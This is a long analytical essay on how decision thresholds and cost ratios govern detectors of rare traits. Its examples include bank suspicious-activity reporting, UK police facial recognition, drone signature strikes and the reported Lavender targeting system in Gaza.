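Vickers and his co-authors developed decision curve analysis for patients, who bear both errors themselves. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. That threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and he can choose that ratio because he would suffer either error. When a state screens its population, false alarms harm the people it flags, while misses harm taxpayers or some future victim. If the state adds up these harms, small gains for many people can outweigh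 a severe loss for one person who never agreed to bear it.

The losses can also fall on the same person repeatedly. A customer with odd but honest habits may set off an alarm every year, and the simple rule counts ten false alarms for that customer the same as one each for ten people. Officials can correct for this by weighting severe or repeated losses more heavily, and the formula works just as well with weighted losses. The total is then fairer, but the customer still hasn't consented as the patient did.

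Another objection is that officials shouldn't trade off some harms at all, or should do so only on very unfavourable terms. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, officials should act only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. The ratio should not be read as a target for the number of errors, because a court could reach ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction by freeing guilty people at random, which would spare no innocent person. Blackstone was also writing about criminal law, and if every flag had to meet his standard, the operator in the running example could not use either list even to decide whom to write to.

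On rights-based views, innocent people have a claim not to be imprisoned or killed that no benefit to others can outweigh, so no cost ratio can express it. But everyone who acts on uncertain evidence will sometimes harm an innocent person, and an absolute ban on doing so would close the criminal courts. People who hold these views still need to say how much risk officials may impose. They could cap the false-alarm rate, which limits each innocent person's chance of being flagged. They could also set a high minimum probability of guilt below which officials may never kill anyone, whatever they believe is at stake. The cost rule could then decide cases above that minimum.

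Officials can also exaggerate the cost of a miss by picturing the worst thing a missed person might do, when they should count the expected harm that acting would prevent. Suppose a terrorist attack would be as bad as 10,000 false alarms, but only 1 in 100 true cases would carry one out, and police action would stop half of those attacks. The cost ratio is then 50, and the police should act above a probability of about 2%. If they used the full 10,000, they would act above 0.01%. In the running example, even the people whom the loose threshold doesn't flag have a 0.02% probability of being true cases, so the police would have to act against all 1,000,000. An official who rejects that result doesn't believe that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

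### Can an operator avoid choosing a cost ratio?

Defenders of the cost rule reply that every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if no one states it. An operator who prefers the loose threshold to the tight one acts as if a miss were worse than about 32 false alarms. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that health care decision makers are often unaware of the ratio behind their decisions or reluctant to reveal it.

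Methods that look neutral also imply a ratio. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy amounts to treating the two errors as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful release as no better or worse than wrongful imprisonment. Another common method maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This amounts to acting on anyone whose probability is above the base rate, so in the running example it treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Feng and colleagues mention a workaround for unknown costs that leads to the same 999. Two analysts who both thought they had avoided value judgements could therefore be using ratios that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

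The reply doesn't prove that operators hold the values their thresholds imply. A threshold may be a vendor's default, or the score below which staff have no time to review cases. Someone who caps the false-alarm rate on principle can deny trading one error against the other, since their principle stays the same when a new base rate changes the implied ratio. But the ratio is still the number of innocent people the operator flags for each extra true case, and officials should be able to defend it.

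### When the chooser escapes one of the costs

The rule gives the right threshold for society only if whoever applies it counts everyone's costs. Elkan points out that if a false alarm costs the decision maker less than leaving an innocent person alone, flagging everybody minimizes the decision maker's costs. Banks come close to this position when they look for money laundering, because they must report suspicious transactions to the authorities. A missed case can bring a large fine, while a needless report takes an employee between half an hour and three hours, according to an official US estimate.

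Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled the consequences. A bank monitors a transaction and receives a signal that it is more or less suspicious. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report. It then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report. A bank that has seen the signal therefore files a report when

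probability of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of filing

If filing a report costs a bank $100 and the government would discover 1% of unreported laundering, a fine of $1 million leads the bank to report anything with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. A fine of $10 million lowers that threshold to 0.1%. The bank's calculation leaves out the investigators' time and the harm to innocent customers.

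Extra reports also make the others less informative. Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions that look suspicious, 8.3% of its reports concern laundering. If it reports everything, only 1% do, and the government learns nothing from them. In the model, a bank facing very low fines doesn't monitor transactions, and one facing very high fines reports them all. The government prosecutes no more laundering under very high fines than under very low ones, and society is worse off because the bank has spent money on useless reports.

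Takáts found a similar pattern in the United States. Fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern fits the model but doesn't confirm it, because prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

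Reporting has since become far more common. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, gives a total of 4.8 million in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), up from 4.3 million in 2022. It also lists more than $1.3 billion in penalties. British firms filed 866,616 reports in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* attributes about 85% of them to banks.

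Investigators do use these reports. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* credits them with helping to deny suspects £230.4 million in assets in the financial year ending 2023, 36% of the total. In the United States, about 10% of the investigations opened by the tax authority's criminal branch in 2025 began with a suspicious activity report. These figures count successes but don't show how many reports were needless. FinCEN also lists about 20,000 reports on people under investigation in five FBI programmes, or 0.4% of the year's total. The 0.4% does not measure the reports' precision, because other agencies use them too and some may prove useful later.

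Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks can improve reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which banks need some pressure to monitor at all and report everything only when fines are excessive.

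Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. A bank would then pay something for its false alarms, and the government could return the fees to the industry as a whole so that only the incentive remained. To bring the bank's threshold into line with society's, the fee would have to reflect both the investigators' time and the harm to innocent customers, which Takáts's model leaves out.

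## What happens when a quota or staffing level sets the threshold?

Many organisations never work out a threshold from costs. They rank everyone by score and take as many names from the top as their staff can handle or their managers ask for. For example, a fraud team with ten investigators who can each look into 100 cases a year would take the 1,000 people with the highest scores. The thousandth person's score becomes the threshold, even though nobody has decided whether that score is good enough evidence for an investigation.

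When a quota or staffing level sets the threshold, whether a person is investigated depends partly on factors unrelated to them. If a team of ten investigators takes 1,000 names and two of them leave, the team takes only 800, and the person ranked 900th is no longer investigated even though their score hasn't changed. If managers then require the remaining staff to take 2,000 names, that person is back on the list, along with 1,000 people the original team would not have investigated.

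### Asking for more names

Suppose managers in the running example raise the quota from 1,000 names to 10,790. The threshold then has to fall from the tight setting to the loose one, precision drops from 50% to 7.4%, and only about 3% of the 9,790 people added are true cases.

Managers need this 3%, the marginal precision, when they decide whether to ask for more names. If each investigation takes a day, the team spends about 2 days per true case on the short list, about 13 on the long one, and about 33 on the added names alone. Managers who look only at the average of 13 will greatly overestimate how productive the extra work is.

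A quota larger than the number of true cases also limits precision. There are only 1,000 true cases, so even a perfect detector would have to flag 4,000 innocent people to meet a quota of 5,000. Precision cannot exceed the number of true cases divided by the quota.

| Names demanded | True cases found | Precision | Precision of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 623 to 800 | 12% to 16% | 20% |
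| 10,790 | 800 | 7.4% | 9.3% |
| 20,000 | 802 to 1,000 | 4% to 5% | 5% |

The ranges hold as long as people with higher scores are at least as likely to be true cases as people with lower scores. At a quota of 20,000, buying a better detector is almost pointless because it could raise precision by at most one percentage point.

A monthly quota has a similar effect, even if it stays the same size. Suppose no new true cases appear and the team works down the ranking 1,000 names at a time. The first thousand contains about 500 true cases, and the second contains between 31 and 300. The trait is rarer among the people who are left because the team has already found many of those who have it.

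An operator can produce more names by lowering the threshold or by removing a check that would have cleared some people, as the UK tax authority did when it dropped an employment check from its screening of child benefit claimants. The demand for more names often comes from superiors. Israeli intelligence officers have described such pressure for targets in Gaza.

### Accuracy below the tested threshold

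Before managers expand a list, they may ask how accurate the detector is. If it was tested at the tight threshold, they will hear that half of its flags are right. A manager who applied that figure to 10,790 names would expect about 5,400 true cases, more than five times as many as exist.

Detectors with the same precision at the tight threshold can perform very differently below it. A detector that recognises one conspicuous type of fraud and scores everyone else more or less at random could also have 50% precision at the tight threshold, but its next 9,790 names would contain only about 5 true cases. An excellent detector with the same precision might find all 500 remaining cases among its next 9,790 names, and the detector in the running example finds 300. To tell these detectors apart, the operator has to investigate a sample of people who score below the tight threshold, because the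 50% figure doesn't measure precision there.

### When limited capacity is a good rule

A small capacity limits harm. A team that can investigate 1,000 people a year can't wrongly investigate more than 1,000, even if its detector is worthless. A fixed threshold sets no such limit, because a software fault or a change in ordinary behaviour could push thousands of people above it overnight. Ranking people by score also requires less knowledge than setting a fixed threshold. The scores need to be in the right order, but they don't have to be calibrated, and the operator doesn't have to know the base rate.

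The protection disappears once the action takes hardly any staff time. An agency whose computer suspends payments automatically can act against 10,790 people as easily as 1,000. Managers may also treat capacity as a target and give idle investigators weaker cases. It would be better to treat capacity as a maximum. If a miss is as bad as 32 false alarms, the team shouldn't investigate anyone whose probability of being a true case is below about 3%, even if some investigators are idle.

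Capacity rules work best for rationing help. A false alarm then means that somebody receives help they needed less than others did, which wastes money but seldom hurts the person. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) analyses programmes that look for the people in greatest need, such as everyone whose income is below a certain level. It compares two ways to reach more of them, using the

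prediction-access ratio = marginal value of expanding access ÷ marginal value of better prediction

Suppose an agency can spend a sum of money on either 100 more places in a training scheme or better data about applicants. If the extra places would let it reach 20 more of the worst-off and the better data would let it reach 10 more, the ratio of the two gains is 2, and the agency should buy the places. If the ratio were below 1, it should buy the data. If the two options cost different amounts, the agency also has to account for the difference.

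Perdomo, who introduced the ratio in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), found that adding places can be a better investment than improving predictions when a programme reaches only a small share of the population. In one of the paper's models, this can be true however accurate the predictions are. Intuitively, if a programme helps most participants, it's better to help two of them than to work hard at identifying the one who would benefit most.

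Perdomo limits the conclusion to interventions that are "social goods (and not harms)", which rules out most systems that nominate people for action. If the long list in the running example is for home repair grants, expanding it gives grants to 9,490 people who needed them less than the true cases did. If the list is for stopping benefits, expanding it takes income from 9,490 people who had done nothing wrong, which is a reason not to expand it.

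### The police database

In 2024, British police chiefs tried setting a threshold on grounds other than the number of leads it produced, but they gave up within about a month.

In retrospective facial recognition, police search for a face from an image they already have, such as a picture of a suspect from a shop camera or a doorbell. Cognitec software compares the image with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share, and returns those that score above a threshold. A trained operator looks at them and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting.

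Each search is an extreme case of screening for a rare trait. Perhaps one or two of the 19 million photographs show the person being searched for, or none if that person has never been in custody. Even if the software wrongly matched only one photograph in a million, an average search would return 19 wrong matches.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the software. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. The change greatly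 reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. The NPCC acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but said it had also significantly reduced operational effectiveness. The documents include complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

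The public learned of the NPL's findings more than a year later. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests, published that December, states that if the right person was in the database, the software returned a match in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. It describes the difference between demographic groups mildly, saying that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. According to Wilding and Boffey, the NPL found that false positives at certain settings were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. POST gives a false-positive figure of 9.9% for Black women at a threshold of 0.8, the highest of any group.

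The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also been unaware of the bias. Its deputy commissioner said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard about it only the week before, and called this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. It also said that people were involved at every step and that trained officers reviewed the results before taking further action. Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would say which threshold was in use.

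### How many of the lost leads were right?

At the higher threshold, 42 of every 100 searches returned nothing when they would have returned at least one possible match at the lower one. With about 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024, that is roughly 9,000 searches a month. We can't judge whether the reversal was reasonable without knowing how many of those searches would have led police to the right person, and neither the government's summary nor Wilding and Boffey's account of the documents includes that number.

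The effect of the higher threshold depends on how many of the 42 searches returned the right person. If none did, it would have spared the police a lot of wasted work without hiding any suspects. If all 42 did, it would have hidden at least three-quarters of the suspects the software could find. If 4 did, the lower threshold would have produced about nine searches with only false leads for each suspect it found, and whether that was acceptable would depend on how much harm the false leads did.

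Neither the forces' complaints nor the detection rate of over 99% shows how many more people the software would miss at the higher setting. An investigator who gets fewer photographs will find the tool less useful whether or not the missing photographs showed the right person. The detection rate suggests only that the software misses few people at the police's own setting, at least with pictures like those in the test.

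Police could test this fairly easily. They could take solved cases with a known offender whose photograph was in the database, run the original pictures at both thresholds, and count how often each search returned the right person. They would also need to include cases where the offender wasn't in the database, since every match in those would be false.

There is a reasonable case for the lower threshold. After a match, an operator first just looks at some photographs, which takes little time and doesn't disturb anyone, while a missed match may leave a rapist free. The cost rule therefore implies that the police should accept many false alarms at this stage and require much stronger evidence before an arrest. But this works only if officers treat a match as a lead and clear wrongly matched people without first turning up at their homes.

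Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also divert police resources. According to the NPCC's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these database searches as of November 2025. Nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a wrong match. POST links retrospective facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

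### More searches and a late replacement

In 2025, while the bias remained, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services urged police forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports. The inspectorate wanted a rule by June that no force should close an investigation before checking any images against the database.

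This rule required searches without requiring anyone to lower the threshold, but it can still reduce precision. It adds cases in which investigators hadn't thought a search worthwhile, perhaps because the picture was poor or they doubted that the offender had ever been in custody. If the right person is in the database less often, a larger share of the matches will be wrong.

Police did run more searches. In the year to March 2026 they ran 291,341, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. The share was 56% in 2024. Police may have lowered the threshold further, but the database may also have grown or the inspectors may have counted searches differently. Without the threshold and a count of correct matches, outsiders can't tell whether police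 are finding more offenders or wrongly suspecting more people.

The same inspectorate published a much more critical report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the report's finding that some investigators did not know that matches were "intelligence rather than evidence". In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action. Some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings weaken the defence of the lower threshold, which depends on people catching the software's mistakes, although they don't show how often officers failed to do so.

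In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test the new algorithm early the next year and put it into operation during 2026. The department's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, described the algorithm as highly accurate and without bias, and said that forces could start to introduce it "from next year". If that happens, police will have waited more than two years since they learned of the problem. The new software can still produce biased results if forces choose the wrong setting, because the government claims that it shows no significant demographic differences at some settings, not at all of them. Forces that get too few leads at those settings will have the same reason to lower the threshold as they had in 2024.

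### Live facial recognition

A watchlist for live cameras holds at most tens of thousands of faces, so each scan has far fewer chances to produce a false match than a search of 19 million photographs. Police have also kept the threshold high. The Met and South Wales Police use NEC software, and its scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's.

The NPL tested this software in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6, it had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and showed no statistically significant differences between demographic groups. The chance of wrongly matching a passer-by was at worst 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reports that this chance fell to 1 in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. It also reports that at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false matches became more common and disproportionately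 affected Black people.

*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a government guide, leaves police to decide the right balance between misses and false alarms "according to operational circumstances", though they must take account of their duty to treat people equally. A force that wanted more alerts could lower the threshold or enlarge the watchlist. In the NPL's test, a list ten times as long produced ten times as many false matches at the same threshold.

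Police have mostly increased the number of people they scan. Forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The 2025 scans would produce about 1,400 false alerts at the NPL's worst-case rate and about 26 at the Met's reported rate of 0.0003%. The two rates needn't agree, because the NPL's is an upper limit from a test and the Met's comes from its own deployments, but the choice between them largely determines how serious the problem looks.

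Unlike lowering the threshold, scanning more people at the same threshold doesn't in itself reduce precision. If wanted people are as common in the new places as in the old ones, correct and false alerts increase in proportion and precision stays the same. If police move on to places where wanted people are rarer, precision falls. This may have happened in the British Transport Police trial, where the only alert was false.

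The number of scans per arrest varies widely. The Home Office credits the Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, with 173 arrests. The other figures below come from *England*, a report by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot | almost 500,000 | 173 | under 2,900 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 |
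| London, January to April 2026 | 1.7 million | 44 | about 38,600 |

The two London figures are hard to reconcile. At its average rate, the Croydon pilot alone would have produced about 86 arrests between January and March, nearly twice the citywide total over four months. Perhaps the total leaves out the pilot or counts only some types of arrest. In any case, scans per arrest don't measure the detector's accuracy, because they also depend on how many wanted people walk past and what officers do after an alert.

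With a high threshold, operators must accept that some days will produce no alerts. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists sessions at the Welsh port of Holyhead with a threshold of 0.64. In three of them, the system detected 3,571 faces and produced one alert, which was correct and led to no arrest. Operators with a quota of ten alerts would have had to lower the threshold or add names to the watchlist, and most of the extra alerts would probably have been false.

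The Home Office is paying for more vans, and in November 2026 it announced a law that would allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. If police apply that test strictly, they will scan crowds with a higher base rate of wanted people, which raises precision without changing the threshold. The test is weak, however, and a busy high street in any large town would probably meet it.

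## How has pattern-of-life targeting worked in war?

Armed forces sometimes attack people because of how they behave, without knowing who they are. Analysts use drone footage and intercepted phone calls to build patterns of life, which are records of people's movements, contacts and habits. If a pattern looks like a fighter's, commanders may order an attack. US officials call this a signature strike, and they call an attack on a named individual a personality strike.

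Both personality strikes and signature strikes can kill bystanders or hit the wrong house. Before a personality strike, though, analysts have collected evidence about one particular person, while in a signature strike the target's behaviour is most of the evidence that they belong to an armed group. A signature therefore works like any other detector of a rare trait, and its precision depends on how many innocent people behave the same way.

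### Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

The CIA began signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, under President George W. Bush, and continued them under Barack Obama, who approved them for Yemen in 2012. Some of the reported signatures, such as handling explosives, were close to direct evidence of fighting. Others were much weaker, such as riding in a truck with armed men through territory that al-Qaeda controlled. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials found the CIA's criteria too lax. Men loading fertiliser onto a truck, for example, might be bomb-makers or farmers.

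Carrying a gun is a poor signature in places where many men own one. If every group of militants carries rifles, and so do half of all other groups of men, seeing rifles only doubles the odds that a group is militant. If 1 group in 100 is militant, the probability rises from 1% to about 2%. Being a "military age male" is even weaker evidence, but the United States has used it as a criterion in the past, according to the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

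Officials argued that the strikes protected US troops in Afghanistan from fighters based across the border, and that they sometimes killed leaders nobody had located. In June 2015 a CIA strike in Yemen killed Nasser al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda's branch there. According to the Washington Post, the agency had not known he was in the group it attacked. In January of that year, the CIA struck a compound near the Afghan border after long surveillance and learned only afterwards that it had killed two hostages, the aid workers Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian.

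### How a counting rule can hide false alarms

After most signature strikes, nobody goes to the site to identify the dead. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

Suppose that a strike kills ten men, four of them militants. If no one investigates, this rule records all ten as combatants. The six false alarms then count as correct flags, and the signature appears to have a precision of 100%. Analysts who judge signatures by such records have no reason to drop a bad one. If they also use the records to train a detector, it will learn to flag people like the six who were not militants.

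In 2016 the US government published totals for its strikes in Libya, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen between 2009 and 2015. It counted 64 to 116 civilian deaths and 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths. By that count, civilians made up at most 5% of the dead. If a fifth of those counted as combatants were civilian men, the share would be above 20%. The government denied that it treated every military-age man near a target as a combatant. But it released no dates or details of individual strikes, so Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, considers the totals almost impossible to assess.

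Outside estimates are higher. Airwars cites the research organisation New America, which put civilian deaths from US actions in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia at between 394 and 570. The United States had admitted to 20 in the cases it had publicly acknowledged. New America's figures cover a different set of countries from the 2016 totals, and perhaps different years, so the gap between the two does not measure the effect of any counting rule.

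The US military's Africa Command announced that a strike in Somalia in April 2018 had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that the dead included a woman and a child, which the command admitted a year after the strike. The Intercept (2023) later found that the task force had mistaken the two for an adult man and never knew how many people it had killed. Calling the dead terrorists can hide such mistakes. The label is hard to defend once a body is identified as a small child's, but a civilian man killed in the same car would have been much easier to leave in the count.

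### Lavender

The most detailed public account of software that nominates people for strikes is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and worked with such software.

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Before each attack, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a commander and find out where he lived. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Its target list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far more than officers could research one by one.

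According to the officers, the army turned to Lavender, a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and looked for them in other residents. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

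Human Rights Watch believes that the system uses positive-unlabelled learning, which starts with a set of known cases and a much larger set of unlabelled people. The unlabelled set contains both undiscovered militants and civilians. When the software gives one of these people a high score, nobody can tell from the training data whether that person is a militant, so someone has to check.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying evidence. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

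A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could not show whether the man was a civilian. B. said the most common mistake was to follow a phone that a militant had given to a son, a brother or a stranger, who was then bombed at home with his family.

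B. also described pressure from above for more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Both decisions served a throughput goal, since the evidence against those people had not changed.

### How many of the 37,000 were wrongly marked?

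The 90% figure measures precision, so it implies that about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 had no affiliation with Hamas. If the staff checked a sample of 300 people, the number wrongly marked would probably lie between about 2,400 and 5,000.

Such high precision is plausible because militants are far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were operatives, Lavender would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% to mark 33,300 of them and 3,700 other people. One version of SKYNET had almost the same rate, 0.18%, but its precision would have been below 5% even if 10,000 phones had belonged to couriers.

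But the 90% figure holds only for the threshold at which the staff drew their sample, and the officers did not give that threshold. B. said that the number of people marked "changed all the time", depending on where the army set the threshold. If the sample came from a shorter list than the one with 37,000 names, the people added later were probably less likely to be militants.

The answer also depends on who counts as an operative. B. said that at times the army used a broader definition, and the machine then flagged police officers and civil defence workers, who help Hamas govern but hardly endanger soldiers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the people who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted a flagged police officer as a correct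 identification.

The invented figures below show how much these two uncertainties matter.

| Assumption about the list of 37,000 | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% are operatives throughout | 3,700 | 90% |
| 90% of the first 20,000 are operatives, but only 50% of the 17,000 added at a lower threshold | 10,500 | 72% |
| 90% are operatives under a broad definition, but 6,300 of these are police and civil defence workers whom a narrow definition excludes | 10,000 | 73% |

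A broad definition raises both the base rate and the measured precision, as with the payroll clerks in the earlier example, but it also changes whom the software picks out. The source who knew the training team objected that training Lavender on civil defence workers' phone use made it more likely to mark other civilians by mistake. The source said this objection applied even if one thought the workers themselves deserved to die.

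Lavender's precision may also have fallen as the war went on, even at a fixed threshold. Bombing drove most of Gaza's people from their homes. If Lavender treated changes of phone and address as suspicious, as the commander's book suggests, families who fled several times would have started to resemble militants avoiding surveillance.

### The people killed alongside the target

Even a correct flag could lead to many civilian deaths, because the army preferred to attack its targets at home. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. An officer called A. gave the example of one operative in a house with ten civilians. If 90% of targets were operatives and every strike killed the target and ten civilians, about 8% of the dead would be operatives.

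Suppose, as in the earlier example of a strike, that commanders count only the deaths of people who are not fighters. To justify a strike that would kill 15 bystanders and whose target is 90% likely to be a fighter, they would have to believe that such a fighter would otherwise kill about 17 people. At a probability of 50%, the number rises to 31. The officers did not rate junior operatives nearly that highly, and one called them "garbage targets".

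The 15 and 20 were limits, not averages, and the army did not attack everyone it had marked, so multiplying 37,000 by these figures would not give a death toll. The officers disagreed about how long the bombing of junior operatives lasted. One said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions, which would place most of it before the army approved Lavender's lists. Another said that a few weeks into the war, the tracking systems included everyone Lavender had marked.

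### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian. It said it had no AI system for identifying terrorists or predicting who might be one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. The IDF also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

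The denial that any such predictive system exists is hard to reconcile with a lecture an army officer gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. The officer, who headed Unit 8200's data science centre, described software that compared people with known militants and ranked them by similarity. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people made the final decisions. According to the lecture, the army first used the software in Gaza in May 2021.

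The dispute over human checks is harder to settle because both accounts could be true. The IDF's directives could require an independent examination, and officers under pressure could still cut it to 20 seconds. The officers' testimony is the only evidence of how often that happened. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the software, or how far it combined the results with other intelligence.

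### Is a statistical rule better than a grieving soldier?

B., one of the officers who defended the system, said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. He said the machine "did it coldly" and that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

He had a point, since a person choosing targets in grief or anger may well be less accurate than a model that applies the same criteria to everyone. To test this in Gaza, the army would have had to give officers and the software the same cases and compare their mistakes, and the officers described no such test. In any case, Lavender replaced a slow process of cross-checking evidence about each person, which is a more demanding comparison than a soldier's instinct.

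Emotion still influenced the most important decisions, because people made them. They set the threshold, defined who counted as an operative and decided how many civilians could die in each attack. B. himself said his superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets, and another officer thought the policy on civilian deaths had an element of revenge. Although the software has no emotions, it will list many innocent people if an angry commander sets the threshold low enough.

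Another officer gave a more practical defence, arguing that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so an army has to accept a margin of error. This may justify spending less time on unimportant targets, but it doesn't justify bombing them on weaker evidence, because an officer too busy to check a target could leave him alone. Sparing a less important target by mistake does less harm, so the cost rule requires a higher probability of guilt before a strike.

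### The boat strikes

Since 2 September 2025, US forces have been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that they suspect of carrying drugs. By early December 2026 they had killed at least 248 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) cites The Hill's count of at least 74 strikes.

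No AI detector is known to have chosen the boats, but the strikes still count as signature strikes because commanders act on what a boat is doing and on intelligence about it, often without knowing who is aboard. In October 2025, the Democratic congresswoman Sara Jacobs said after a classified briefing that Pentagon officials had told lawmakers they did not need to identify the people on a boat before attacking it. When the military killed two people on 5 December 2026, it announced that their boat was on a known trafficking route and that "confirmed intelligence" showed its involvement, but it did not publish the intelligence.

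The strikes destroy most of the evidence of whether the suspicion was right, but the US Coast Guard boards and searches suspected drug boats on the same routes. *Coast Guard Did NOT Report 21% Of Suspected Trafficking Boats* (Malashenko, 2025) reproduces a letter in which the Coast Guard gave its results for September 2024 to early October 2025.

| Area | Suspect boats stopped | No contraband aboard | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
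|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The Coast Guard's precision was thus about 81% if a true case is a boat with contraband, and 89% if it is a boat whose crew had apparently committed any federal crime. Precision was lower in an earlier Coast Guard report, which found no drugs in 27% of boardings, according to Putterman (2025), *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches*. Malashenko was correcting a social media post that had reversed the numbers and claimed that 79% of the boats were carrying nothing.

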